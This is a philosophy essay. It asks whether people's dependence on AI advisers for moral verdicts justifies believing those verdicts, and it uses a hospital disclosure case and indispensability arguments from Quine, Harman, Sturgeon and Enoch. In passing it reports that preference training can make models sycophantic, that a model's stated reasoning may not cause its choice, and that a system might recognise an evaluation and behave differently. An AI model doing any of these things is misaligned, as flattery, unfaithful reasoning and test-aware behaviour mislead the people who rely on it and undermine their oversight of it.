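# Whether Reliance on AI Advisers Justifies Belief in Their Normative Judgements

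## The argument and the terms it uses

An indispensability argument concludes that people have good reason to believe a claim because they need it for some purpose. The best-known ones concern numbers, which seem indispensable to science. Others concern truths about what people ought to do, including moral truths. AI advice is a new candidate, because people now ask AI systems what to do and may come to need the answers. If they did, would that need justify them in believing the advice, only in following it, or in neither? The question belongs partly to epistemology, the theory of knowledge and justified belief, and partly to metaethics, the study of what moral claims are and whether any of them are true.

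### The hospital committee

A man has an incurable cancer and does not know it. His family asks the hospital to withhold the diagnosis because they expect the news to spoil the time he has left. The doctors disagree, and the hospital's ethics committee consults an AI adviser, which is an AI system that people ask what to do and that returns a verdict, with or without reasons. The adviser answers that the patient must be told. The case is invented but plausible. *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank, 2018) lists mediating ethical discussions in hospitals among the practical uses of such systems.

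A normative judgement is a judgement about what someone ought to do, what they have reason to do or believe, or what is good or bad. "The patient must be told" is a normative judgement and also a moral one, but not all normative judgements are moral. For example, "you ought to repeat the biopsy before you decide anything" may just be practical advice. The adviser may add that most patients in this position want to know, or that the hospital's own rules require disclosure. The committee can check these claims against a survey and the rulebook, but no survey can establish by itself whether this patient must be told.

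The committee relies on the verdict if it uses the verdict as a basis for its decision. Reliance in this sense is a matter of conduct. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), a study of how people choose among AI advisers, distinguishes reliance from trust, which involves a willingness to be vulnerable to another party. It also cites earlier work in which people accepted advice despite reservations about the system that gave it. The chair of the committee might likewise treat "he must be told" as true when she plans the conversation with the family, and still not believe it. Philosophers call this attitude acceptance, and it is the attitude a barrister has towards a client's innocence.

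Another member of the committee might go further and believe the verdict. If he believes it because the adviser has better information about how patients react to bad news, he defers to the adviser on a matter of ordinary fact. If he believes it only because the adviser gave it, this is pure moral deference. People do seem to change their opinions in this way. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) describes an experiment in which participants who faced a moral dilemma received ChatGPT's advice either with or without a supporting argument. The advice influenced their judgements in both conditions. *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) reports that participants rated human advisers as more trustworthy than language models but found the two equally persuasive on everyday dilemmas.

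Such experiments show what people come to believe. Whether they should believe it depends on epistemic justification, the kind of support that makes it reasonable to think a belief is true. Suppose the committee would argue less and sleep better if every member firmly believed the verdict. The belief would then be useful, but its usefulness would have no bearing on whether the patient must be told. This is the main difficulty for any indispensability argument, because need looks like a practical reason for belief, while the conclusion is supposed to be about truth.

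### The model: why believe in numbers?

The standard example of an argument that claims to get from need to truth is the one philosophers attribute to W. V. Quine and Hilary Putnam, which answers a puzzle about evidence. Numbers and sets have no location and no effects, so it is hard to understand how anyone could have grounds for believing in them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indispensability Argument in the Philosophy of Mathematics* points out that we can see and taste eighteen grapes, but not the number eighteen.

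The answer is that the grounds come through science. Take Coulomb's law for the force between two charged particles:

F = k |q₁q₂| / r²

Here q₁ and q₂ are the charges, r is the distance between the particles and k is a constant. A physicist uses the law to study particles and has no interest in numbers for their own sake. But the law mentions a real number, k, along with multiplication and absolute value, and physics has nothing as good to put in its place. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indispensability Arguments in the Philosophy of Mathematics* gives the argument in two premises, which come to this:

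- We ought to believe in all and only those entities that are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
- Mathematical entities are indispensable to our best scientific theories.
- So we ought to believe in mathematical entities.

The attribution is loose, since this version differs in several ways from what either Quine or Putnam wrote. Two of Quine's doctrines support the opening premise. Naturalism, the doctrine that science is the place to find out what exists, supports the word "only". Confirmational holism, the doctrine that observations confirm theories as wholes, supports the word "all", because it implies that any evidence for Coulomb's law is also evidence for the mathematics in it. Putnam thought that anyone who used numbers in physics and then denied their existence was guilty of "intellectual dishonesty".

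"Indispensable" must mean more than "impossible to eliminate", because a theorem of logic shows that we can eliminate any entity from a theory if we don't mind what the result looks like. On the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, an entity is dispensable only if the theory that remains is still attractive by the usual standards, such as simplicity and explanatory power. The same applies to AI advisers. A committee can always do without one by tossing a coin, so the test is whether the deliberation that remains would still be worth having.

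Hartry Field attacked the argument by denying that science needs mathematics. He rewrote a large fragment of Newton's theory of gravitation without numbers, and concluded that mathematics is a convenience that shortens calculations and need not be true. Penelope Maddy attacked the step from needing mathematics to believing it. Physicists who analyse water waves often assume that the water is infinitely deep, and no one takes the success of the analysis as evidence that the assumption is true. Each objection has a counterpart in the hospital case. The committee might be able to manage without its adviser, or it might need the adviser's verdicts only in the way physicists need the assumption about depth, in which case needing them would not justify believing them.

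### From numbers to AI advisers

The idea of a machine that gives moral advice is older than today's chatbots. In *The artificial moral advisor*, Giubilini and Savulescu (2017) modelled their adviser on the philosopher Roderick Firth's "ideal observer", an imagined judge of moral questions. The adviser would be disinterested, dispassionate and consistent like Firth's observer, but unlike the observer it would take account of the user's own principles and values. They hoped it would compensate for the biases of human moral psychology and strengthen people's moral autonomy. According to *AI as IA* (2025), which discusses using AI to enhance human thought, the adviser would start from the user's stated values and use its superhuman capacity for handling information to work out what they imply.

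An adviser of this design would owe the committee a conditional answer: given your principles, tell him. The committee could believe that much on the ordinary ground that the machine is good at drawing inferences, and would need no indispensability argument for it. But it would still have to decide whether its principles were the right ones. The harder case is an adviser whose verdict has no such condition attached, and for that case the argument runs as follows:

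1. We cannot carry out project P without relying on the normative judgements of AI advisers.
2. P is rationally non-optional: it would be irrational to give it up.
3. If something is indispensable to a rationally non-optional project, we are epistemically justified in believing it.
4. So we are epistemically justified in believing the normative judgements of AI advisers.

Nobody seems to have stated this argument in print. It is adapted from David Enoch's argument for the existence of objective normative truths in general, which he first gave in his 2003 dissertation, *An argument for robust metanormative realism*. The numbered form adapts Worsnip's summary of Enoch's reasoning in *Explanatory Indispensability and Deliberative Indispensability*. The application to AI is not Enoch's, and he may well reject it. The literature on AI and ethics also discusses indispensability, though sometimes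 to support the opposite view. Rivelli (2025) argues that a machine trained on human texts cannot choose among the ethical frameworks in those texts, so a human being must make the choice. On that view, AI-assisted deliberation cannot do without human judgement. This is compatible with the AI adviser also being indispensable, since a hospital might need both the adviser and the people who set its terms.

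A defender of the argument has to find a project P that satisfies both premises. The obvious candidate is practical deliberation, which *Deliberative indispensability and epistemic justification* (McPherson and Plunkett 2015) describes as the project we engage in when we seek to choose what to do. It is plausible that no one can rationally give that up, but people deliberated for thousands of years before computers, so premise 1 looks false of it. A committee might well need an AI adviser for a narrower project, such as settling every disclosure dispute in a large hospital group within a day, but it could rationally drop that project and let the disputes take a week.

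The argument also has a gap between premise 1 and the conclusion. Premise 1 is about relying on judgements, and the chair of the committee has already shown that a person can rely on a judgement without believing it. The conclusion follows only if P requires the judgements to be true, or at least requires us to believe them and not merely use them. Quine faced the same gap with numbers and closed it almost by fiat, by holding that someone who believes a theory but withholds belief in the objects it mentions is engaged in double-talk. It is not clear what would close the gap in the hospital's case. A committee that follows advice does not thereby endorse a theory, and its members can act on the verdict and keep an open mind about it without contradicting themselves.

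### What the argument might establish

The phrase "believing the normative judgements of AI advisers" covers at least three beliefs: that there are normative truths, that the adviser's outputs are normative judgements, and that a particular verdict, such as the one about the patient, is true. An argument could justify one of these beliefs without justifying the others.

Enoch was interested in the conclusion that there are normative truths. When the committee asks whether the patient must be told, it proceeds as if there were a correct answer, and perhaps it could not sincerely deliberate otherwise. If so, the same is true of a committee without an AI adviser. This version of the argument therefore doesn't depend on the adviser, and someone who already believes in normative truths gains nothing from it.

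Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, showed how far the question of whether an AI adviser's outputs are normative judgements depends on one's metaethics. Cognitivists hold that a moral judgement is a kind of belief, and non-cognitivists that it is something more like a desire or an emotion, which would be much harder to build into a machine. Internalists hold that a genuine moral judgement must carry some motivation to act on it. They would therefore view a machine with no motives as they view the psychopath, who can sort right from wrong but makes moral judgements only in inverted commas. Externalists do not require this motivation. Frank and Klincewicz concluded that the least demanding recipe for a machine that makes moral judgements combines cognitivism and externalism with anti-realism, the denial that there are moral facts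 independent of what people think and feel. The nearest existing theory is fictionalism, on which moral talk is systematically mistaken but worth keeping up for practical reasons. This result is awkward for the argument about AI advisers, because the easiest way to make their outputs count as moral judgements is to adopt a view on which "he must be told", taken literally, is not true.

Lu (2026) sets a stricter standard in *Meta-ethics and AI*. On this standard, an AI system has an ethics of its own only if it can work out for itself which moral principles to follow, form intentions based on them, and revise them when it finds them inconsistent. Lu holds that current language models meet none of these conditions, and that the "moral judgements" they generate are products of next-word prediction and of training on human ratings. Lu bases this view mainly on how developers train the models,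 and less on tests of what the models can do. Lu offers the three conditions as a working threshold for a particular inquiry, not as an analysis of the ordinary concept of morality. Wider opinion is divided in a similar way. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) contrasts accommodating views, on which a sufficiently complex functional organisation would be enough for moral agency, with sceptical views, on which present systems lack consciousness, moral understanding or the ability to act for reasons.

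The committee probably doesn't need to settle whether AI advisers make judgements. A thermometer's reading can be correct even though the thermometer makes no judgement about fever. Likewise, the sentence "the patient must be told" can be true or false whether or not the system that produced it judged anything. In this argument, an adviser's "normative judgements" can therefore mean the normative claims its outputs express.

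The argument is least able to establish the verdict itself, which is what the committee wanted to know about. Enoch noticed the analogous problem in science. In a passage that Worsnip quotes, he observes that the explanatory project needs, in the first instance, "whatever it is that our best explanations quantify over", that is, whatever must exist for those explanations to be true, rather than electrons in particular. Belief in electrons requires a further premise, which physics supplies: our best explanations do mention electrons. Even then the belief is tentative, since a better physics might drop them. The same problem arises in the hospital. Deliberation may need there to be some truth about what the committee ought to do, but it does not follow that the truth is "tell him" and not "respect the family's wishes". A further premise must connect this adviser's verdicts with the truth, and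 the committee's need for an adviser cannot supply it, because the committee would need one just as much if the one it had were bad.

The committee would struggle to establish the connection by checking the adviser's answers. Frank and Klincewicz compared an AI that detects moral facts to a microscope, and noted that nobody could easily verify that the AI was working. The only test they could find was to see how its answers fit with our other values, principles and judgements about cases, adjusting each to the others until they cohere (philosophers call this reflective equilibrium). But the committee would have deliberated that way anyway. If it endorses the adviser only where the adviser agrees with its own considered view, it has little reason to follow the adviser where they disagree, which is where it would want help.

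In their 2018 paper, Klincewicz and Frank turned this worry into a comparison of risks. If engineers build an adviser on the assumption that there are moral facts, but have no reliable way to discover them, the adviser may present a bias as a finding and leave its users worse off than if they had never asked. Their example is the choice of which patient receives a liver. An adviser built on anti-realist assumptions avoids that danger because it does not claim to report moral facts, and works like an automated food critic. But its users then have no reason to prefer its taste to their own, except where it has better information about consequences, so there is little reason to build it. Klincewicz and Frank judged the anti-realist adviser less dangerous but doubted that it was worth having.

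Their dilemma is somewhat too neat because, as they acknowledged in the earlier paper, realism and anti-realism in this simple form are not the only options. Some philosophers deny that moral facts are independent of human minds but still hold that people can make moral mistakes, for instance by failing to think through what they are committed to. On such a view, an adviser could be right where the committee is wrong without detecting mind-independent moral facts. Realists and anti-realists would both still need some reason to think that the adviser is right.

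### Four views of what reliance justifies

Suppose the committee cannot do its work without the adviser. The older debates yield four views of this situation. On the explanatory view, which descends from Gilbert Harman's challenge that moral facts seem to explain nothing we observe, need justifies belief only when the thing needed has a place in our best explanations, so the committee's dependence gives it no reason to believe the verdict. On the deliberative view, which extends Enoch's position, a role in deciding what to do can justify belief just as well as a role in explaining what happens. On the acceptance view, the committee may act on the verdict and reason from it without believing it. On the reliability view, however badly the committee needs an answer, it may believe the verdict only if it has evidence that the adviser is right more often than wrong on questions of this kind.

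## The view that only a role in explanation justifies belief

According to the explanatory view, we have reason to believe in something only if we need it to explain what we observe. This standard seemed to work for numbers and electrons, and the view applies it to moral claims as well. The hospital committee observes an AI system producing the sentence "the patient must be told". On this view, the sentence is evidence that the patient must be told if that fact is part of the best explanation of why the system produced it. Otherwise, the committee has learned something about the system but nothing about its own obligations to the patient.

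### Harman's challenge

In *Ethics and observation*, Harman (1977) began by asking whether we can test moral principles. In one sense we can. Take the principle that we should always prefer five people alive and one dead to one alive and five dead. A doctor who can save either one badly injured accident victim or five others should save the five, which seems to confirm the principle. But the principle also recommends that a surgeon cut up a healthy man who has come in for tests to save five patients who need organs, which counts against it. However, this test takes place entirely in our heads, because we only compare the principle with our feelings about an imagined case.

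A real case seems more promising. Someone turns a corner, sees children pour petrol on a cat and set it alight, and immediately thinks it is wrong. Harman was willing to call this an observation. The judgement depends on the observer's moral outlook, but all observation depends on some background theory. Even seeing that children are burning a cat requires knowing a good deal about children, cats and petrol.

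A problem arises when we ask why the observer had the thought. Harman compared her with a physicist who sees a vapour trail in a cloud chamber and thinks, "There goes a proton." The physicist's training explains part of this, but the best explanation also includes a proton that caused the trail, which reflected light into his eye. If his training alone explained the thought equally well, the thought would be no evidence of a proton. To explain the observer's thought about the cat, we seem to need only the children, the petrol and her moral sensibility. Adding that the act really was wrong explains nothing more about why she thought so.

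The principle that it is wrong to cause needless suffering may well explain why burning the cat is wrong, but it doesn't explain why anyone thinks so. The word "observation" can hide this difference, because it covers both what a person observes and the person's observing it. Harman considered one apparent exception, in which the children burn the cat because it is wrong. He replied that their belief that it is wrong moves them, and would do so even if it were false.

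Harman thought we have a reason to believe in numbers that we lack for moral facts, although we can see neither. He argued that physicists need mathematics to explain what they observe, but nobody ever seems to need a purely moral assumption for that purpose.

Harman was not a moral sceptic, and he thought it too strong to say that we have evidence only for claims that help to explain observations. Claims about the average American citizen never explain what we observe about any particular American, but we can get evidence for them by studying particular Americans, because the average is nothing over and above the individuals. We could similarly have evidence for moral facts if they reduce to natural facts that do explain observations. According to Cline (2015), in *Moral Explanations, Thick and Thin*, Harman himself adopted this solution. The challenge is therefore strongest against moral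 facts that do not reduce to anything else, which are the kind Enoch defends.

### Sturgeon's reply

Nicholas Sturgeon answered Harman in "Moral Explanations". The lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *24.231 Ethics* (2009) set out his test for whether an assumption is relevant to an explanation. If an assumption is irrelevant, then even if it were false, the event would still have occurred and our explanation of it would be no worse.

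Philosophers on both sides accept that moral facts supervene on natural facts, which means that two acts cannot differ morally without also differing in some natural respect. So if what the children did had not been wrong, they would have been doing something else, such as pouring water on the cat to clean its fur (Cline's example). The observer would then not have thought it wrong, so the wrongness was relevant after all. Sturgeon argued in the same way about larger events. If slavery had been less bad, it would have involved less suffering, and the American anti-slavery movement would probably have grown more slowly.

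Some judgements fail this test. A man who hates children, and thinks that any child having fun must be up to no good, would have condemned these children whatever they were doing. His judgement happens to be true, but the wrongness of the act does not help explain why he made it. Whether a person's judgements depend on the moral facts is thus an empirical question, and the answer may differ from one person to the next.

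Harman could object that Sturgeon has changed too much, and that we should suppose only that the act was not wrong, with the children, the petrol and the cat exactly as they were. The observer would still have thought the act was wrong. Sturgeon granted this but replied that ethics and physics get the same result on either version of the test. Supposing that this same act was not wrong means supposing that our background moral beliefs are wildly mistaken. If a physicist's background theory were equally mistaken, so that vapour trails did not indicate protons, she would still see the trail and think "proton".

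This is a good answer to the argument as Harman first put it, but it leaves two objections unanswered. MIT OpenCourseWare lists both as worries behind Harman's position. First, we know roughly how protons bring physicists to believe in protons, but we have no comparable account of how wrongness brings anyone to believe in wrongness, unless wrongness reduces to something natural. Second, the natural facts already seem to provide the whole explanation. In an example from MIT OpenCourseWare lecture slides, Charles believes that Alice is good because she kept her word when it was hard to do so. Once we know that she kept her word, her goodness has nothing left to explain, so it looks epiphenomenal, a by-product with no effects of its own. By-products can still pass Sturgeon's test. Barometers do not cause storms, but if the barometer had not fallen, the storm would probably not have come, because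 the air pressure would have been different.

According to Cline, Sturgeon replied that this reasoning would rule out far too much. Brain states underlie beliefs and pains just as natural facts underlie moral ones, yet few philosophers conclude that beliefs and pains explain nothing. Field (2010) judges that Harman won the exchange, but that Sturgeon could do better with a "programme explanation". For example, particular molecules at a square peg's corners block it from entering a round hole, but its squareness is still a good explanation because it ensures that some molecules or other would have blocked it. Wrongness might likewise ensure that there is some cruelty or betrayal for people to react to.

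Cline is less hopeful. The moral explanations that sound right tend to use words like "kind" and "oppressive", as in "kindness encourages friendship". If such words merely describe, and speakers add the praise or blame from their shared background, then these explanations are not evidence for irreducible moral facts. Defenders of such facts must then rely on explanations that use "good", "right" and "wrong", which are the least convincing. Cline's argument depends on a contested theory of what words like "kind" mean. If it is correct, it counts against the hospital's adviser, because "must" in "the patient must be told" belongs with "good", "right" and "wrong". Sinclair (2011), in *The explanationist argument for moral realism*, adds that even a good moral explanation would not establish the realist's claims about what moral facts are.

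The explanatory view has difficulty meeting its own standard. The rule that we should believe only what helps to explain our observations is itself a claim about what we ought to believe, and it doesn't obviously explain any observation. Someone who holds the view must make an exception for the rule, reduce it to natural facts, or admit that something besides explanation can justify belief. A critic who raises this problem must still say what an adviser's verdict is evidence of, so Harman's question is still worth asking. In one respect it is easier to answer for a machine than for a bystander, because we know what the machine's developers trained it to do.

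### Delphi

Delphi is the simplest case. Jiang and colleagues presented it in 2021 as a model that takes a short description of a situation and returns a moral judgement, such as "it's bad" or "you shouldn't". Talat, Blix and colleagues (2021), in *A Word on Machine Ethics*, examined how it worked. Its training data consisted of pairs, each with a description of a situation, s, and a judgement that a person had written about it, j. The developers had not yet released all the details of the training, so Talat and colleagues assumed the usual method, which is to adjust the model so as to maximise

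Σₙ log p(jₙ | sₙ)

Here p(jₙ | sₙ) is the probability that the model assigns to the nth human judgement, given the nth situation. Training thus makes the judgements in the data as probable as possible. No term in the formula represents whether a judgement is true. If the people who supplied the data had written that doctors should hide bad news from the dying, the same procedure would have produced a model that gave that advice. Talat and colleagues say that we could reasonably expect such a model to match a poll of the population behind its data, but not to do more than mimic that population.

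The population was narrow. Delphi's developers combined five existing datasets, all drawn at least partly from Reddit. Three relied entirely or substantially on one forum, where people describe a quarrel and ask strangers whether they were in the wrong. Where the sources described the crowd workers who labelled the material, those workers were overwhelmingly white and lived in the United States.

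Delphi's answers fit this history better than they fit the idea that it detected moral facts. It judged that drinking soy milk is bad if you are allergic to soy, which is a matter of health, and that you shouldn't drink coffee if you are a Mormon, which is a rule of a particular church. A detector of moral facts ought to distinguish these from wrongdoing, but we wouldn't expect that of a system that has learned which disapproving phrases people attach to which situations.

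### What explains a current adviser's verdict?

The same diagnosis may not apply to the adviser in the hospital. Delphi's developers trained it to reproduce short verdicts. Current systems go through several kinds of training, which *Artificial Persons* (Howells-Whitaker and Lazar 2026) divides into pre-training and post-training, and they also use additional computation when they answer. Suppose that the hospital's adviser is such a system. We can then ask, for each stage, whether explaining its verdict requires a moral fact.

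In pre-training, developers train the model to predict the next word in an enormous body of text, including professional codes, court judgments, novels about deathbeds and papers on medical ethics. Much of this text favours telling patients the truth, so a sentence recommending disclosure becomes a likely continuation of a description like the committee's. To explain this, we need to cite the fact that people wrote those texts, and perhaps the fact that many of them believed patients have a right to know, but we do not need to assume that patients have that right.

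In the next stage of training, human raters compare the model's answers. Developers train a second model, called a reward model, to predict which answers the raters prefer, and then train the adviser to give answers that the reward model scores highly. A rater might prefer the answer "tell him" because she thinks it correct, or because it is clear and kindly phrased, but the effect on the adviser is the same. The explanation of the adviser's answers must again mention the raters' preferences, but it works equally well whether or not those preferences track normative truths.

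Some developers also write principles down. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite the constitution that Anthropic, an AI company, wrote for its model Claude. It describes the character and values the model should have, and is much more than a list of prohibitions. If such a document gives weight to honesty and to people's control over their own lives, it may explain why the adviser sided with disclosure. Harman's remark about the children applies here almost word for word. The developers wrote the principle because they believed it, and their belief would have influenced the model in the same way if it had been false.

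In the last stage, the adviser may do something that looks like working out the answer. Before it replies, it might write that the patient has affairs to settle, that he will probably guess the truth anyway, and that his family's distress does not entitle them to decide for him. The first two premises are natural facts. The third is a moral claim, which the adviser uses because earlier training made it available and gave it weight. Good reasoning can improve on the training data, for instance by exposing an inconsistency between two common opinions, but it doesn't supply a correct moral premise to start from. The committee also can't assume that the written reasons produced the verdict. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar cite experiments in which a model's stated chain of reasoning did not cause the action it chose, though they also cite methods that can sometimes distinguish such cases from those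 in which it did.

So no stage of the explanation seems to require the fact that the patient must be told. The explanation does need a lot of mathematics, because nobody can describe the training without probabilities and functions to maximise. On the explanatory view, then, the adviser's moral advice is better evidence that numbers exist than that the advice is true.

This explanation is only a sketch. Brophy (2025), in *Black Box Deployed*, stresses that a language model's decision process spreads across billions of parameters, and no one could trace this particular verdict through them. The conclusion that moral facts are unnecessary therefore rests on what we know about the general kind of process involved. Harman's claim about the woman who saw the cat had no stronger basis, and less was known about her.

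The adviser might pass Sturgeon's test. Suppose the patient had told his doctor, before his medical tests, that he would rather not know the result. If the adviser would then have recommended silence, its verdict depends on a detail that most people think is morally relevant. An adviser that recommended disclosure in every case would resemble the man who hates children. But passing the test shows only that a system's verdicts change with features that people treat as morally important. Training on human judgements would produce this sensitivity whether or not people are right about which features matter.

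### Moral facts behind the training data

A defender of the adviser may reply that the argument so far does not trace the explanation back far enough. If asked about the charge on a proton, the adviser will answer "positive" because its training texts contain that answer. Physicists wrote that answer because of experiments on protons, so the fact about protons indirectly helps explain what the adviser says. Perhaps moral facts help explain the human judgements in the training data in the same way, and perhaps the data preserve moral knowledge as they preserve physics.

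This reply shows that the objection cannot just be that the adviser repeats what it has read, since that would discredit everything else the adviser produces. But the reply works only if Sturgeon was right about human beings. Doctors have changed their answer to the hospital's question. They used to withhold cancer diagnoses routinely, and in many countries they now generally disclose them. An adviser trained only on the older medical literature would probably tell the committee to keep quiet. Someone on Sturgeon's side could say that the practice changed partly because the concealment was wrong, just as slavery's badness helped to bring about the movement against it. Someone on Harman's side would say that better treatments, lawsuits and the complaints of lonely and deceived patients brought about the change, and that the wrongness of concealment explains nothing further.

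Even if Sturgeon is right, the adviser is further removed from the moral facts than the people who wrote its training texts, and we know that its training aimed at human judgements and preferences. An adviser that succeeds in training will match people's mistakes as well as their correct judgements. This undermines the suggestion that wrongness could explain the adviser's verdicts as squareness explains the behaviour of the peg. The cases that the adviser condemns may have wrongness in common, but they may also have in common that people tend to disapprove of them, and the training gives us independent reason to think that this second property explains the verdicts. Feedback makes matters worse if raters reward answers that please them. Lu notes that training on human preferences can make language models sycophantic, so that they flatter and agree with their users.

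Physics texts also contain mistakes, but experiments remove many of them before a model is trained on the texts, and we can use experiments to check the model afterwards. Moral argument removes some mistakes too. Talat and colleagues describe ethics as a continuing process of debate and dissent from accepted norms, and they object to Delphi partly because averaging the opinions of a given moment cannot replace that process. Averaging treats the first few dissenters as errors. A current adviser improves on Delphi because it has at least been trained on the dissenters' arguments and can set them out, but its training includes nothing like an experiment to determine which dissenters were right.

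At best, then, the reply supports the adviser on questions where moral facts already shape what most people think. Whether burning cats is wrong may be one such question. The committee's question is probably not one, because families, doctors and writers on medical ethics disagree about it, which is why the committee wanted advice.

Harman's own answer would support reliance on the adviser better than Sturgeon's. Harman was a relativist as well as a reductionist. On a simple version of such a view, "the patient must be told" just means that the standards of his community require it. A system that accurately predicts the community's judgements is then measuring something close to a moral fact, and calling it a mimic is no criticism. But the advice also becomes less interesting. The committee could get much the same information from a cheaper survey, and a daughter who rejects her community's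 standards could accept the verdict as true and still ask why it should decide how her father spends his last months.

### Agreement between advisers

Suppose that the committee consults five advisers from different companies, and all of them say the patient must be told. One might argue that the truth of their judgement best explains their agreement. Arguments of this kind have an excellent record in science. In the early twentieth century, Jean Perrin compared estimates of the number of molecules in a fixed quantity of a substance, drawn from phenomena as different as the jiggling of particles in a liquid and radioactive decay. The estimates roughly matched, which would have been an astonishing coincidence if molecules did not exist.

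Perrin's argument was strong because his methods differed from one another. Agreement between the five advisers would be no coincidence even if there were no moral facts, because their developers draw on much of the same public text and train their systems in similar ways. Delphi's data show how easily one source can be mistaken for several. Its developers listed Scruples, Social-Chem-101 and Moral Stories as separate datasets, but these three drew on the same Reddit forum, and Moral Stories was itself built on Social-Chem-101. Two models trained on different datasets from the list might agree about a quarrel between flatmates simply because the same forum users had judged similar quarrels.

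This common cause explains the advisers' agreement without appeal to moral truth. It doesn't show that they are wrong, since their answers about protons also agree because of shared texts, and those answers are right. If the committee already had grounds for trusting the common source, it could trust all five advisers, much as it could trust five copies of a good textbook, but the fifth copy would add very little to the first. How much their agreement should raise the committee's confidence depends on how independent the advisers are, which is a question for the reliability view.

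Agreement between AI systems would be more impressive if their training data gave us reason to expect disagreement. For example, developers might train separate systems on the writings of traditions with sharply different views of death and family duty, and find that the systems agree after reasoning about the case. Lu allows for something similar, suggesting that if some moral truths hold for everyone, a future AI system with a developed capacity for open reflection could converge with human beings on some of them, since both would be testing their judgements against reasons, counterexamples and demands for consistency. But the systems might instead agree because they share standards of consistency, or because the traditions had more in common than their surface disagreements suggested. Such convergence would still be worth taking seriously, much more so than the same answer from five similar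 products.

### Explaining the adviser's own behaviour

Explanation might still justify the belief that the adviser makes normative judgements, rather than just producing sentences that look like them. Lu's conditions of moral reasoning, moral intentionality and moral reflection bear on this belief. Lu claims that once a system has all three capacities, and they are "empirically indispensable to explaining the agent's behaviour", denying that it has a morality of its own "appears ad hoc". This is an ordinary scientific argument from explanatory indispensability. We credit people with beliefs and intentions because we can't otherwise make sense of what they do, and Lu sees no principled reason to treat a machine differently if the same were true of it.

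Lu defines the conditions by what a system can do and does not include consciousness among them. A critic may object that a perfect mimic could pass for a system with all three capacities. Lu replies that scientists never rule out every possible mimic, and that they are right to attribute inner capacities when these most simply explain sustained and novel behaviour.

The argument is modelled on board games. When IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, observers explained its success by enormous calculation and human-designed rules for evaluating positions, and did not need to credit it with any insight into chess. AlphaGo, which later beat the best human players of Go, learned from human games, and its successors learned by playing against themselves. Professionals began to study and adopt moves the machines had found. Lu thinks it would be hard to deny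 that AlphaGo had some understanding of Go. In ethics, a system like Deep Blue would show mere "moral conformity", whereas a system like AlphaGo would develop principles that its designers had not supplied, apply them to unfamiliar cases, and teach people something.

The analogy with Go raises a difficulty for Lu. In Lu's example of military drones, a drone that gets better at sparing medics through training does not reflect morally, because it has only learned to earn more reward points. But AlphaGo's successors also learned by reinforcement, with victory as the reward, and Lu still regards their insight as real. If training by reward can produce understanding of Go, then training a moral adviser by reward does not by itself show that it lacks understanding of ethics. Lu needs some further difference between the cases, and the most plausible one is that the rules of Go determine what counts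 as winning, whereas a developer's reward scheme only records what someone wanted.

Lu classes current language models with Deep Blue. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar rate them considerably higher. They judge that frontier language models can already set out the major moral theories well enough to pass a graduate examination, pick out the morally relevant features of new cases, and combine those features into reasoned judgements, with more consistency across different framings than people typically show. In their view, the models can also regulate their behaviour according to long and complex documents. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar call this "considerable normative competence".

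They do not conclude that current models are full moral agents. They discuss John Rawls's idea that a person, for political purposes, is someone with two moral powers: a capacity for a sense of justice and a capacity to form and pursue a conception of the good. They believe that no current AI system has these powers, and they doubt that the powers will emerge unless developers deliberately build them in. So they agree with Lu that current models lack something important, but disagree about how much the models already have.

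The disagreement is largely about whether it matters where a system's principles came from. For Lu, a system that behaves well because of externally imposed constraints does not yet intend to do what is right. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask instead whether a system's commitment to its principles would hold up under pressure, for example when keeping to them worked against its interests. They allow that training or a written constitution could produce such a commitment, and they point out that human commitments owe a good deal to moral education. Their criterion seems better, since few people derived their own principles from scratch and we do not usually say that the rest make no moral judgements. It can also be tested by running the same system through many variations of a situation, although Howells-Whitaker and Lazar warn that a sophisticated system might recognise the test and behave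 differently. Brophy, who assumes that language models have no moral agency or understanding, would set the whole question aside and judge them by how well their behaviour matches what people widely accept as moral.

Whoever is right about this, the committee would not learn whether the patient must be told. Many of the moral judgements people make are false. Lu says explicitly that the three conditions do not decide between the view that some moral claims are true and error theory, the view that moral claims are systematically false. If error theory were correct, an AI system could still reason about morality, form intentions and revise its principles, and every moral verdict it gave would be mistaken. The comparison with Go does not show that an AI system's moral judgements are true either. AlphaGo's strange moves could have been blunders, and we know that they weren't because it won. If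 a moral adviser produced strange new principles and people began to adopt them, that would show originality and influence, but people with false theories can have both.

The argument may even count slightly against the verdict, at least on Harman's terms. In his example, the bystander's moral sensibility explained her thought and left nothing for the act's wrongness to explain. If Lu's argument succeeded, it would show that the adviser has a moral sensibility of its own. We would then have a fuller psychological explanation of why it said "the patient must be told", but we would still not need to suppose that he must be told.

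## The view that a role in deliberation justifies belief

Sturgeon had tried to show that moral facts help to explain what we observe. David Enoch instead concedes to Harman that the basic normative truths cause nothing and that our explanations can do without them. He thinks we are justified in believing in them anyway, because we can't do without them when we decide what to do. If he is right, the hospital committee can look for justification in its own deliberation, and need not show that the truth of "the patient must be told" played a part in the adviser's training.

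Enoch developed the argument of his dissertation in a 2007 article, *An Outline of an Argument for Robust Metanormative Realism*, and in the third chapter of his book *Taking Morality Seriously* (2011). He concludes in favour of robust realism, the view that there are objective normative truths that do not reduce to natural facts or depend on anyone's attitudes.

### Enoch's answer to Harman

Harman's challenge rests on a rule of parsimony, that we should not believe in more kinds of things than we need. Faraci (2012), in *David Enoch, Taking Morality Seriously*, points out that Enoch accepts this rule. But the rule excludes only redundant beliefs and doesn't specify what we might need a belief for. Harman assumed that only explanatory need counts. Enoch challenges anyone who agrees with Harman to name a difference between explaining and deliberating that would justify belief in what we need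 for the first but not the second, without assuming the point in dispute.

His own argument treats the two needs alike. In the version that Worsnip discusses, it comes to this:

- If something is indispensable to a project that is itself indispensable, we are epistemically justified in believing that it exists.
- Deliberation is an indispensable project.
- Irreducibly normative truths are indispensable to deliberation.
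- So we are epistemically justified in believing that there are irreducibly normative truths.

The argument requires two kinds of indispensability. A thing is instrumentally indispensable to a project if removing it would destroy, or at least greatly reduce, whatever reason we had to engage in the project. A project is intrinsically indispensable if we cannot or ought not to give it up. Ghosts are instrumentally indispensable to ghost-hunting, since there is little reason to hunt them if they don't exist. But a ghost-hunter is free to give up ghost-hunting, so his need for ghosts does not justify his believing in them.

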